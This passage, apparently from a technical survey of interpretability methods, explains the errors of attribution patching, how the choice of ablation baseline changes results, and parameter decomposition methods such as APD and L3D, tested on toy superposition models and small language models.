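Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied when attribution patching overlooks components that matter. One cause was saturated attention, which they correct by computing the softmax exactly. They recompute the attention weights with the replacement query or key, then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the example above, the changes are −0.5 and +0.5 instead of close to zero. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes, but everything after the softmax is still a linear approximation.

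The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If nonlinearities make the gradient overstate the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which is ten times too small.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the component above sits in a ten-layer model and one later layer carries its whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other eight estimates stay at 0.01. The result, $1.08 / 9 = 0.12$, is this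 close to the true 0.10 by luck, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

The evidence that cancellation was the cause is mixed. For the three neurons that GradDrop rescued most clearly, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled.

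AtP\* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts such as one that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, and the same prompt with Beijing. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including those used to check each candidate with a real activation patch. This measure penalises missed components more than false positives, which the check exposes. Plain attribution patching outperformed every other method they tried except AtP\*, including patching random groups of components. AtP\* improved on it mostly through the softmax correction. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

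They evaluated the ranking of the estimates, not their size. The ranking is enough for a shortlist that someone will check, as it was for pruning.

### How close the estimates come

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. They looked at the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons), and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). The table gives the correlation with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Each cell lists attribution patching first, then relevance patching (RelP), their replacement for it.

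| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Gradients work well for attention outputs in most of these models and poorly for the residual stream. Nanda had expected the poor residual stream results, because patching the residual stream is a large change and disrupts layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before each layer. Results for MLP outputs vary most, from 0.91 in Gemma2-2B to 0.01 in GPT-2 Large, where the estimates are useless. Part of the problem may be the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 Small acts almost as an extension of the token embeddings.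 *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored sparse autoencoder features instead, and also found the estimates accurate except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too low.

RelP changes only the backward pass. It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, and does the same with the factor $\Phi(x)$, between 0 and 1, by which GELU multiplies its input $x$. This partly fixes the earlier GELU example, in which the gradient score for the piece $P_2$ had the wrong sign. RelP multiplies the piece's contribution of −3 by $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.159$ instead of by the slope and gives −0.48, which has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the right size. With a ReLU, the factor and the slope are both 0 when the neuron is off, so $P_2$ would still score zero.

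*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP also works well for connections between larger modules of Llama 3.1. But on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table, RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62. Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in these tests, so saturated softmaxes remained a source of error.

Estimates can also correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size, since doubling every estimate would not change the correlation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates for connections between components were about twice the true effects on average and explained only 27% of their variance.

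In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on the task with the two names, and 42% to 69% on recalling facts. The name task, which much of this research relies on, is therefore a fairly easy test. The two results aren't quite comparable, though, because the factual prompts had a random token swapped in rather than a matching name.

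Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, not to the one at the component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Adding the second-order term $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, moved the head up to 12th.

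A single correction of this kind achieves little on a saturated softmax. In the example with scores of 10 and 0, it raises the predicted fall from 0.00045 to 0.0027, but the true fall is 0.5. Zhang and Wang also propose splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one. Five steps of 2 would predict a fall of 0.45, but would require ten backward passes. In their tests, five steps cut the error from 18% to 3% on the name task in GPT-2, but only from 61% to 57% on facts in Gemma-2-9B.

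Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a GPT-2 example. They also found that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove it. Within one prompt, many of the errors had the same sign, so one can measure a small sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the median error in that sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates.

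### When the exact measurement misleads

All these comparisons treat the effect of patching one component as the ground truth. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead tests whether a method finds a set of connections that can do the task by itself. It keeps the connections that the method scores highest, replaces the activations passing through all the others, and compares the result with the full model, using sets of ten different sizes. On this benchmark, 0 is a perfect score, and randomly chosen connections score about 0.7.

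On the name task in GPT-2, exact patching scored 0.02 and attribution patching 0.03. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching did worst, at 0.49, while attribution patching scored 0.15, a learned mask 0.03, and a version of integrated gradients 0.01. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once.

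*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention self-repair, in which lowering one attention score has little effect because the weight shifts to another position with a similar value. For example, a head with scores of 10, 10 and 0 at three positions, and values of 1, 1 and 0, outputs 0.99998. Setting the first score to 0 shifts its weight to the second position, and the output is still 0.99995. Setting both high scores to 0 lowers it to 0.667. The gradient for either high score is close to zero, as is the exact effect of setting that score alone to 0. Neither test shows that the output stays near 1 only if at least one of the two scores is high.

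GIM flattens the softmax during the backward pass only, so that positions with different values get more weight and the gradient doesn't vanish. It also holds the scaling in layer normalisation fixed. GIM achieved the best results on the benchmark's test of sets of components. But Zhang and Wang found that it predicted the effect of patching single components less well than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible, because GIM estimates the effect of changing several things together. That kind of estimate is more useful for finding active parameter components, which requires removing many components at once.

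### What to put in a component's place

To measure the effect of removing something, one has to decide what takes its place. The attention score of 10 shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the score is usually around 9, and that on some other prompt it is −10:

| Replacement for the score of 10 | New weight | Actual fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| its mean, 9 | 0.99988 | 0.00008 | 0.00005 |
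| zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00045 |
| its value on the other prompt, −10 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

The gradient is roughly right when the baseline is the mean, because the attention score then looks inactive. It fails with either of the other baselines, which make the score look essential.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm a model's predictions. The replacement deletes information about the input, and the harm from this deletion is what one wants to measure. It can also cause what they call spoofing, by inserting misleading information or creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the predictions least. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average.

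For the median component in GPT-2 Small on the name task, replacement with zero did nine times as much damage as replacement with the optimal constant. A value from a randomly chosen prompt did nearly six times as much, and the mean did three times as much. Under a fixed threshold, many components could therefore count as active with zero and inactive with the optimal constant. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. The rank correlation with a reference ranking, which used values from a matched prompt containing different names, was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

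Comparing matched prompts doesn't reveal components that do the same thing on both. Both prompts about John and Mary call for a name, so swapping the activation of a component that detects this changes nothing. Nanda notes that the comparison therefore gives no information about how the model predicts that a name comes next. Matched prompts are also hard to construct for behaviour that doesn't fit such a regular template. Marks and colleagues used zero as the replacement value when they had only a single input, and mean activations when they tested whole circuits.

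Parameter decomposition uses zero as the replacement value, because deleting a component from the weights sets its output to zero. A component that writes the same vector on every input therefore counts as active on every input, whereas replacing its output with the mean would make it look inactive. If "active" means needed for the model's output, zero gives the better answer. Li and Janson's figures for zero also come from heads and layers that were not trained to be removable, while a decomposition can search for components that are removable without harm on most inputs. Spoofing is still possible, since removing one component can give later layers a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

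## Five features in two dimensions: attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) learns components from scratch, and at every training step it uses gradient scores to decide which ones to train on which inputs. Braun and colleagues first tried it on a network so small that one can work out the right components by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed this network to study how a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Its task is to copy its input through a bottleneck:

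$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

In the smallest version, the input $x$ has five features and $W$ has two rows and five columns. $W$ maps the five numbers to two, its transpose $W^\top$ maps those two back to five, and the biases $b$ and the ReLU reduce the errors in the result. Training adjusts only 15 numbers, ten in $W$ and five in $b$.

How the network stores features in $W$ depends on how often they are on. Elhage and colleagues found that with dense features, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. When each feature is off 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and the columns of $W$ form a pentagon. Braun and colleagues used even rarer features, each on with probability 0.05 and, when on, taking a random value between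 0 and 1.

### Why each column should be a component

Take an idealised pentagon in which the five columns have length 1.203, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.447. A column's dot product is 1.447 with itself, 0.447 with each of its two neighbours and −1.171 with each of the other two columns. If only the first feature is on, at a value of 1, the ReLUs receive these numbers:

- first output: $1.447 - 0.447 = 1$
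- its two neighbours: $0.447 - 0.447 = 0$
- the other two: $-1.171 - 0.447 = -1.618$

The output is a perfect copy. However, the bias that removes the interference also reduces the signal, so a feature at 0.5 comes out as 0.276.

On this input, setting all four columns of $W$ other than the first to zero, along with the matching rows of $W^\top$, leaves the output unchanged. Partially removing them doesn't change the output either. If we multiply a neighbouring column by $m$, its ReLU receives $0.447m - 0.447$, which is never positive for $m$ between 0 and 1. The first column therefore passes the strict test of "active" by itself, under every possible mask.

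This is why Braun and colleagues expect one component per column. If $w_c$ is column $c$ of $W$ and $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, the components are

$$Z^{(c)} = w_c\, e_c^\top, \qquad \sum_c Z^{(c)} = W$$

The five components add up to $W$, each has rank one, and an input with one feature on needs only one of them. As matrices, they are linearly independent in the ten-dimensional space of possible $W$s, so none of them is redundant, even though five directions are too many for a basis of the plane.

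### One training step

APD starts with a set of components filled with random numbers. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of inputs (2,048 of them for the toy model), with one backward pass for each output.
2. Compute every component's gradient score on every input.
3. Pool the scores from the whole batch and keep the highest ones.
4. Run each input again with only the components kept for it, whose sum is $\kappa(x)$.
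5. Compute three losses and adjust the components to lower them. The original network stays fixed.

The third step, called batch top-k, selects components across the whole batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. A fixed number would not suit the five-feature data, where 77% of inputs have no feature on and need no components. Braun and colleagues set the average to $k = 0.211$ components per input, which allows 432 selections across 2,048 inputs.

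The total loss is

$$\Bigl\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Bigr\rVert^2 + \beta\, D\bigl(f(x \mid \theta),\, f(x \mid \kappa(x))\bigr) + \alpha \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \lVert P_{c,l} \rVert_p^p$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, $s_c(x)$ is 1 if APD kept component $c$ on this input and 0 if not, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component in weight matrix $l$. The first loss, faithfulness, makes the components sum to the original weights. The second is called the minimality loss, although it only compares outputs. Since $k$ already limits the number of components, this loss can be low only if those few are enough. The third, simplicity, pushes the kept components towards low rank.

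The minimality loss tests only one mask per input, which removes every inactive component completely. This test uses the loose definition of "active", which a collection of unrelated expert networks plus a remainder would satisfy. APD relies on its attribution scores to exclude such false decompositions. It computes these scores at the original weights, where an unrelated expert has no special influence on the output, so the remainder may well score higher and be selected instead of the expert.

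Matching outputs may also not be enough for deeper networks, because different computations can give the same output. Braun and colleagues therefore required certain hidden activations to match as well in some of their other models. Requiring this everywhere would not work, because inactive components add interference to the hidden layers. A later ReLU removes that interference, but it is never present in a run without those components. Braun and colleagues also tried a version without top-k that penalises the scores themselves, but it did less well in early experiments, for reasons they did not identify.

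### The description-length argument

Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity losses from the description-length principle behind their three aims. If naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits and recording the strength of each rank-one piece takes $\alpha$ bits, the description of an input takes

$$\sum_{c \text{ active}} \bigl(\log_2 C + \alpha\, \mathrm{rank}(P_c)\bigr)$$

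The first term counts active components and leads to the minimality loss. The second adds up their ranks and leads to the simplicity loss. With five components and $\alpha = 8$, an input with one active rank-one component takes 10.3 bits, while recording a strength for all five components would take 40 bits.

We can use this to compare two decompositions of the toy model, counting $W$ once and keeping the number of names at five. If $W$ is a single rank-two component, every input with an active feature takes $2 \times 8 + 2.3 = 18.3$ bits. If each column is its own component, an input takes 10.3 bits per active feature. The columns take more bits than the single component when two features are active together (20.6 against 18.3), but this happens on only about 2% of inputs. Averaged over the data, the columns take 2.6 bits per input, compared with 4.1 for the single component.

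The precision $\alpha$ sets how finely the method splits a network. At $\alpha = 0$ rank carries no penalty, so everything merges into one component. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. For the toy model, the columns score best at any precision above about 0.3 bits.

The argument concerns an average over the data, so the best decomposition depends on which inputs are in the training set. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked Sharkey, one of the method's developers, what APD would do with a car whose speedometer and steering wheel are always used at the same times. Merging them would leave one fewer component to name. They agreed that separating the two requires inputs on which only one of them matters. Similarly, if two features of the toy model always appeared together, APD should return their columns as one component.

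The rank term's weak point is its assumption that the record contains a strength for each rank-one piece, since APD uses only one score per component to decide which components to keep. If the record needed only those scores, rank would drop out of the formula and the simplicity loss would need another justification. The developers have acknowledged that this part of the derivation is still unsatisfying.

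Rank also has to be replaced by something smoother, because it changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values $\lambda_m$, each raised to a power $p$ of at most 1:

$$\lVert P \rVert_p^p = \sum_m \lvert\lambda_m\rvert^p$$

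This penalty is based on the Schatten norm. A matrix with a single singular value of 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with two singular values of 0.707, but at $p = 1$ the first has a penalty of 1 and the second 1.41, so the loss favours the matrix of lower rank. Unlike rank, the penalty also falls when a matrix is scaled down.

### How the two passes filter interference

In the toy model, each component has one piece in $W$ and one in $W^\top$. A piece's reading and writing directions swap roles on the backward pass, so the piece in $W$ reads input $c$ on the forward pass and along $w_c$ on the backward pass. The piece in $W^\top$ reads along $w_c$ on the forward pass and from output $c$ on the backward pass. A piece's gradient score is the product of its two readings.

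The table shows both readings in the idealised pentagon when only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, and the backward pass starts from the first output.

| Piece | Forward reading | Backward reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| column 1, in $W$ | 1 | 1.447 | 1.447 |
| its neighbours, in $W$ | 0 | 0.447 | 0 |
| the other two, in $W$ | 0 | −1.171 | 0 |
| column 1, in $W^\top$ | 1.447 | 1 | 1.447 |
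| its neighbours, in $W^\top$ | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| the other two, in $W^\top$ | −1.171 | 0 | 0 |

Every unwanted piece picks up interference on one of the passes. In $W$ this happens on the backward pass, and in $W^\top$ on the forward pass. The reading on the other pass is zero, so the interference disappears from the product. The other four outputs add nothing, because no signal gets back through their ReLUs. (The two neighbours sit exactly at the threshold, where software usually sets the slope to 0.)

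Only the first component gets a score, which is correct. But its score, $1.447 + 1.447 = 2.894$, is too large, because deleting the component lowers the output by only 1. One reason is that the component has a piece in each of two layers, and the score counts both. This double counting would matter little for batch top-k if it inflated all scores equally.

Braun and colleagues contrast this with a transcoder, which uses a threshold in the forward pass to filter out interference. APD's components have no such threshold, so the scores must filter it out instead.

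### When two features are on

The filtering can fail when two features are on together. Suppose the first and third features are both at 1. Their columns are 144 degrees apart and largely cancel, so the network returns 0 for both. The second column lies between them and picks up interference from each, so the network returns 0.447 for the second feature even though that feature is off. The next table compares the scores with the actual change from deleting each component, both as a root mean square over the five outputs.

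| Component | Score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The order is reversed. Deleting component 1 would stop the cancellation and raise the third output from 0 to 1, but the score doesn't reflect this because the ReLU at that output is off. The piece $P_2$ of the single neuron scored zero for the same reason. A method that kept only the top component would choose component 2, which outputs nothing by itself because its feature is off. Reproducing the network's output requires all three components.

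In the five-feature data, about 5% of the inputs with at least one active feature have exactly two, with columns that are not neighbours. The effect is usually weaker than in this example, because most active features are below their full value. Still, five directions are crowded in a plane. The cosines between different columns of a pentagon have a root mean square of 0.61, the lowest possible for five directions in two dimensions. For 40 directions in ten dimensions, the lowest possible value is 0.28.

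Training was brittle for the smaller network. Braun and colleagues got their results only after they calculated the scores from the decomposed model (the current sum of the components) instead of the original network. The change did not help in other settings. They blame the brittleness on interference, and Sharkey told Filan that gradient descent also has more trouble moving vectors around each other in a plane, where there is little room to pass.

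Neither remark fully explains why the source of the scores mattered. It probably mattered because the components do not yet add up to $W$ early in training. Gradients from the original network are then computed at different weights from the components' sum, so a component with a strong effect in that sum can get a low score. With this much interference, that may be enough to select the wrong component. Once the components add up to $W$, both sources give the same scores.

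### How well APD recovers the columns

Braun and colleagues tested two sizes of the toy model, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten. For each column of $W$, they found the component whose matching column points in the most similar direction. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths. A perfect match gives 1 for both.

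| Network | Mean cosine | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are nearly perfect. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees, and 0.996 to 5.1 degrees.

These two measures alone don't establish that APD separated the features. They compare one column at a time and ignore the rest of the component, so a single component equal to the whole of $W$ would score 1 on both. The plots of individual components for the smaller network are stronger evidence, because they show that each component has a single dominant direction.

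The length ratios show that the components are 7% to 11% too short, an effect called shrinkage. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Braun and colleagues suspect a conflict between matching the output and the Schatten penalty, and a simplified calculation shows how this would work. Let a component point in the right direction with length $a$, where the correct length is $\ell$. If the error in the output grows as $B(\ell - a)^2$ and the penalty as $Aa$, the total is lowest at

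$$a = \ell - \frac{A}{2B}$$

A small amount of shrinkage lowers the penalty at once but hardly affects the output, so any positive penalty makes the component too short.

The components still add up to $W$, so the missing part of each column must be in the other components. Faithfulness and simplicity therefore conflict, as Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out. Their method, which has no simplicity loss, recovers the same columns at almost full length. Braun and colleagues suggest a further cause. The original network's output contains some interference that its ReLUs fail to remove, and a component can match that output better if it includes a little of the other columns.

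### A gated network built by hand

Braun and colleagues also tried APD on a network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each on with probability 0.05. Each bit switches on one function of $x$, a random combination of a cosine and a sine, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Ten neurons approximate each function with straight segments. A function's neurons are usually spread over two layers, but no neuron is used for more than one function, so the correct decomposition has four components that share no neurons.

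This proved harder than the pentagon, even though nothing is in superposition. Small changes in the training settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues show one run that they describe as cherry-picked from many. In that run, the output matches the original network's almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each component belong to a single function. But some components contain weights that are zero in the original network, and others are missing part of a layer that ended up in other components.

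Sharkey told Filan that this network "gave us a lot of grief" and blamed gradient scores. However, the developers had also tried computing the scores by deleting components one at a time, mostly on this network, and noticed little difference. They gave no figures, so this is weak evidence against blaming the gradients alone.

We would also expect this from a gate. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10g - 12)$, where $g$ is the control bit. With $x = 3$ and the bit on, the neuron outputs 1. The score for its input weights is $3 + 10 = 13$, while deleting them lowers the output by 1. With the bit off, the score and the effect of deletion are both 0. The gradient overstates the effect by a factor of 13 when the bit is on, but both tests select the same component.

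Braun and colleagues suggest two other causes, neither of which they tested. Networks with hand-set weights may be harder to decompose than trained ones, or the simplicity loss may treat layers unevenly. This loss adds up a separate penalty for each matrix, which could discourage a component from keeping a few weights in a separate layer.

### Memory, the choice of k and wrong selections

The first obstacle to using APD on larger networks is memory, because each component stores as many numbers as the network has weights. This is trivial for a matrix with ten entries, but for a network with 67 million weights, 10,000 components would require 670 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues expect that in the worst case, where the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, memory use would grow with the square of the network's size. Later methods avoid this by storing only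 rank-one pieces, each of which takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

The second is that someone has to choose $k$, the average number of active components, before training. The table lists the settings for the three networks. The last row gives the average number of features or functions that are on per input, which seems the natural choice for $k$.

| Setting | 5 in 2 | 40 in 10 | Gated |
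|---|---|---|---|
| weight on faithfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| weight on minimality | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| weight on simplicity | 0.7 | 20 | 5 |
| power $p$ in the penalty | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| $k$ | 0.211 | 1 | 0.2217 |
| average number on | 0.25 | 2 | 0.2 |

For the network with 40 features, $k$ is half the average number of active features. The loss weights also vary a great deal. Sharkey told Filan that the developers searched for a $k$ that produced the components they already knew to be right. Nobody can do this for a language model, because the right components are unknown. In a larger toy network with 100 features, a high $k$ led APD to spread some features over several components, while a lower $k$ led it to put two features into one component.

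Filan asked why the description-length principle doesn't determine such settings, as it can determine how complicated a curve to fit to data. Sharkey answered that several continuous quantities are involved, including output error and the simplicity penalty, and that one has to fix some of them before asking how short the description can be. He therefore expected a range of good trade-offs instead of a single best one.

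The third obstacle is that training reinforces whichever components the scores select. Only the kept components receive a gradient from the comparison of outputs. When APD keeps a component on an input, it trains that component to produce the right output there, which tends to raise its score on similar inputs. This is useful early in training, because if two components both respond weakly to the same feature, one usually scores slightly higher, gets more training and takes over the feature.

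The same process can reinforce a mistake. In the example with the first and third features on, keeping only component 2 would train it to take on parts of columns 1 and 3. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that systematic errors in the scores therefore become systematic errors in the components. They add that the sharp cut-off between kept and dropped components tends to make training unstable.

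APD can lose components that it never selects. For the network with 40 features, Braun and colleagues started with 50 components so that they could lose ten. Filan suggested training components to matter less on the inputs where they weren't selected, which would at least give them some correction. Sharkey thought this might be useful but could not recall the developers trying it.

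## Decomposing gradients instead of weights

APD uses gradients to select components, but the components must add up to the weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which drops that requirement and decomposes the gradients. The parameters of a large network can move in many directions without hurting performance on the training data, and Chrisman and colleagues expect even more such directions when performance has to hold on only some of the inputs. L3D searches for the directions that do change the output, aiming for a set in which only a few affect the output on each input.

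### The objective and a training step

L3D differentiates the divergence $D$ between the network's output on an input $x$ and a reference output $y$, which gives the gradient

$$g = \nabla_\theta D\bigl(f(x \mid \theta),\, y\bigr)$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, for networks that output probabilities, and a squared error for the others. The reference can't be the network's own output on $x$, because the divergence would be at its minimum and the gradient would be zero. Chrisman and colleagues considered a uniform output, which ignores the data, and the average output, which may not resemble any real output. They settled on the output for another, randomly chosen input, although all three options seemed to work in early tests.

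With squared error, the gradient is proportional to

$$\sum_o \bigl(f_o(x \mid \theta) - y_o\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta f_o(x \mid \theta)$$

APD computes these output gradients one at a time. L3D computes a weighted mixture of them in one backward pass, however many outputs there are. The weight on each output is its distance from the reference, so an output that is the same for both inputs contributes nothing.

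L3D then learns two matrices. Each row of $V_{\text{in}}$ turns a gradient into one number, and the matching column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in parameter space. A training step goes as follows:

1. Pair each input in a batch with a random reference from the same batch.
2. Compute the gradient for each pair at the original weights.
3. Multiply each gradient by $V_{\text{in}}$, which gives one number per direction.
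4. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero.
5. Multiply by $V_{\text{out}}$ to rebuild the gradients.
6. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error, then rescale every direction to length 1.

The error is the length of the difference between the real and rebuilt gradients, divided by the length of the real ones:

$$L = \frac{\lVert g - V_{\text{out}} \Lambda V_{\text{in}}\, g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

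Here $\Lambda$ sets the dropped numbers to zero. The arrangement is that of a sparse autoencoder, with gradients in place of activations.

The activity of direction $k$ on an input is the absolute value of the product of row $k$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ and the gradient, averaged over many references. A direction is therefore active if a small step along it would move the output towards or away from typical outputs.

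To save memory, L3D stores each direction in a low-rank form called a Tucker decomposition, a small core matrix multiplied by a thin matrix on each side. For a 250 by 250 weight matrix and a 25 by 25 core, this takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500.

### Four toy models

L3D's first test was on the network that copies five features through two dimensions. In the idealised pentagon, when only the first feature is on, the gradient is nonzero only in the weights that leave the first input or enter the first output (and in that output's bias), so one direction can rebuild it. L3D found one direction per feature, nearly parallel to the network's own columns. Some pointed the opposite way, because a direction and its negative rebuild gradients equally well.

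The error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to inputs with several features on. The error on a single input of this kind can be much larger. In the pentagon, when the first and third features are both 1, only the second output is above zero, so the whole gradient passes through it. If we leave out the biases and count the two matrices as separate weights, the five correct directions together capture only 12% of the gradient's squared length, an error of 94% on that input.

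In the second network, ten features pass through five hidden dimensions, and each output is a weighted sum of all ten. The mechanisms now share weights, since all ten features reach a given output through the same few parameters. L3D again found one direction per feature, with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues also recovered the coefficients of the sums from these directions, with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

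The third network had 30 features that activated in groups of five, so each mechanism should have rank five. Given eight directions of rank three, L3D used one for each of the six groups and left two unused. Without the spare directions, training often got stuck. Rank-one directions gave almost as low an error as rank-five directions, so a low error doesn't establish a mechanism's rank.

The last and hardest network squares five features using four hidden layers with GELU, so its output may not change linearly with the weights. L3D found one direction per feature, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to the 10% setting, which allows only half a direction per input when there are five directions. This may not fully explain the error, because an input has on average only about a quarter of an active feature.

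They used this network to test how far from the original weights a local direction remains informative. They added a multiple $\delta$ of one direction to the weights and measured the change in output on 1,000 inputs. The matching output changed a great deal, while the others hardly changed. Larger steps began to affect the other outputs too, though still far less than the matching one, and steps along two directions at once mostly didn't interfere with each other. This is good evidence that gradients remain informative some distance from the original weights, at least in a small network.

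### A story model and an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used 100 directions and 10,000 snippets of 16 tokens each. The reconstruction error was 40%, so the rebuilt gradients missed 16% of the original gradients' squared length.

For each direction, they listed the snippets on which it was most active and the next tokens it affected most. One direction was active on "Thank", where the next word is "you", and another on phrases like "shook his", where the next word is "head". Some were less specific, including one that L3D selected for 41% of the data. Chrisman and colleagues judged that most of the 100 directions had a recognisable role, but they had no control group and didn't report changing the model's weights along any of them.

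The same procedure gave a lower gradient reconstruction error, 23%, on a block of the image classifier MobileNetV3-small. But the directions were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee interpretable directions.

### Gradient clusters and Fisher matrices

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) had already used gradients to look for a language model's "quanta", its term for indivisible modules that each retrieve a fact or carry out a basic skill. If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the gradients of its loss on those tokens should point in similar directions.

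They tested this on 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million parameters (not counting embeddings) predicted correctly with at least 90% probability. They scaled the tokens' gradients to equal length, compared every pair by angle and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason, but in one it predicted many different numbers that each continued a sequence.

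This method sorts inputs into clusters, and a quantum is "active" on a token if the token is in its cluster. Each token therefore has exactly one active quantum. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. In their own data, the loss on most tokens improves at several different sizes as models grow, which suggests that several quanta contribute. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that quanta found after training often don't match interpretable skills.

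Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, allow several factors per input. They decompose the Fisher matrix, which describes how the model's whole distribution over answers responds to a small change $\delta$ in the weights:

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^\top, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

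Matena and Raffel approximate the matrix for each input $i$ as $\sum_j c_{ij}\, h_j h_j^\top$, where the coefficients $c_{ij}$ are nonnegative and each $h_j$ is a direction in parameter space. A component is active to the extent that its coefficient is large, meaning that a small step along $h_j$ would change the model's predictions on that input. The full matrices would be too large to store, so they use random projections to compress the gradients to at most about 16,000 numbers and later reconstruct the directions approximately.

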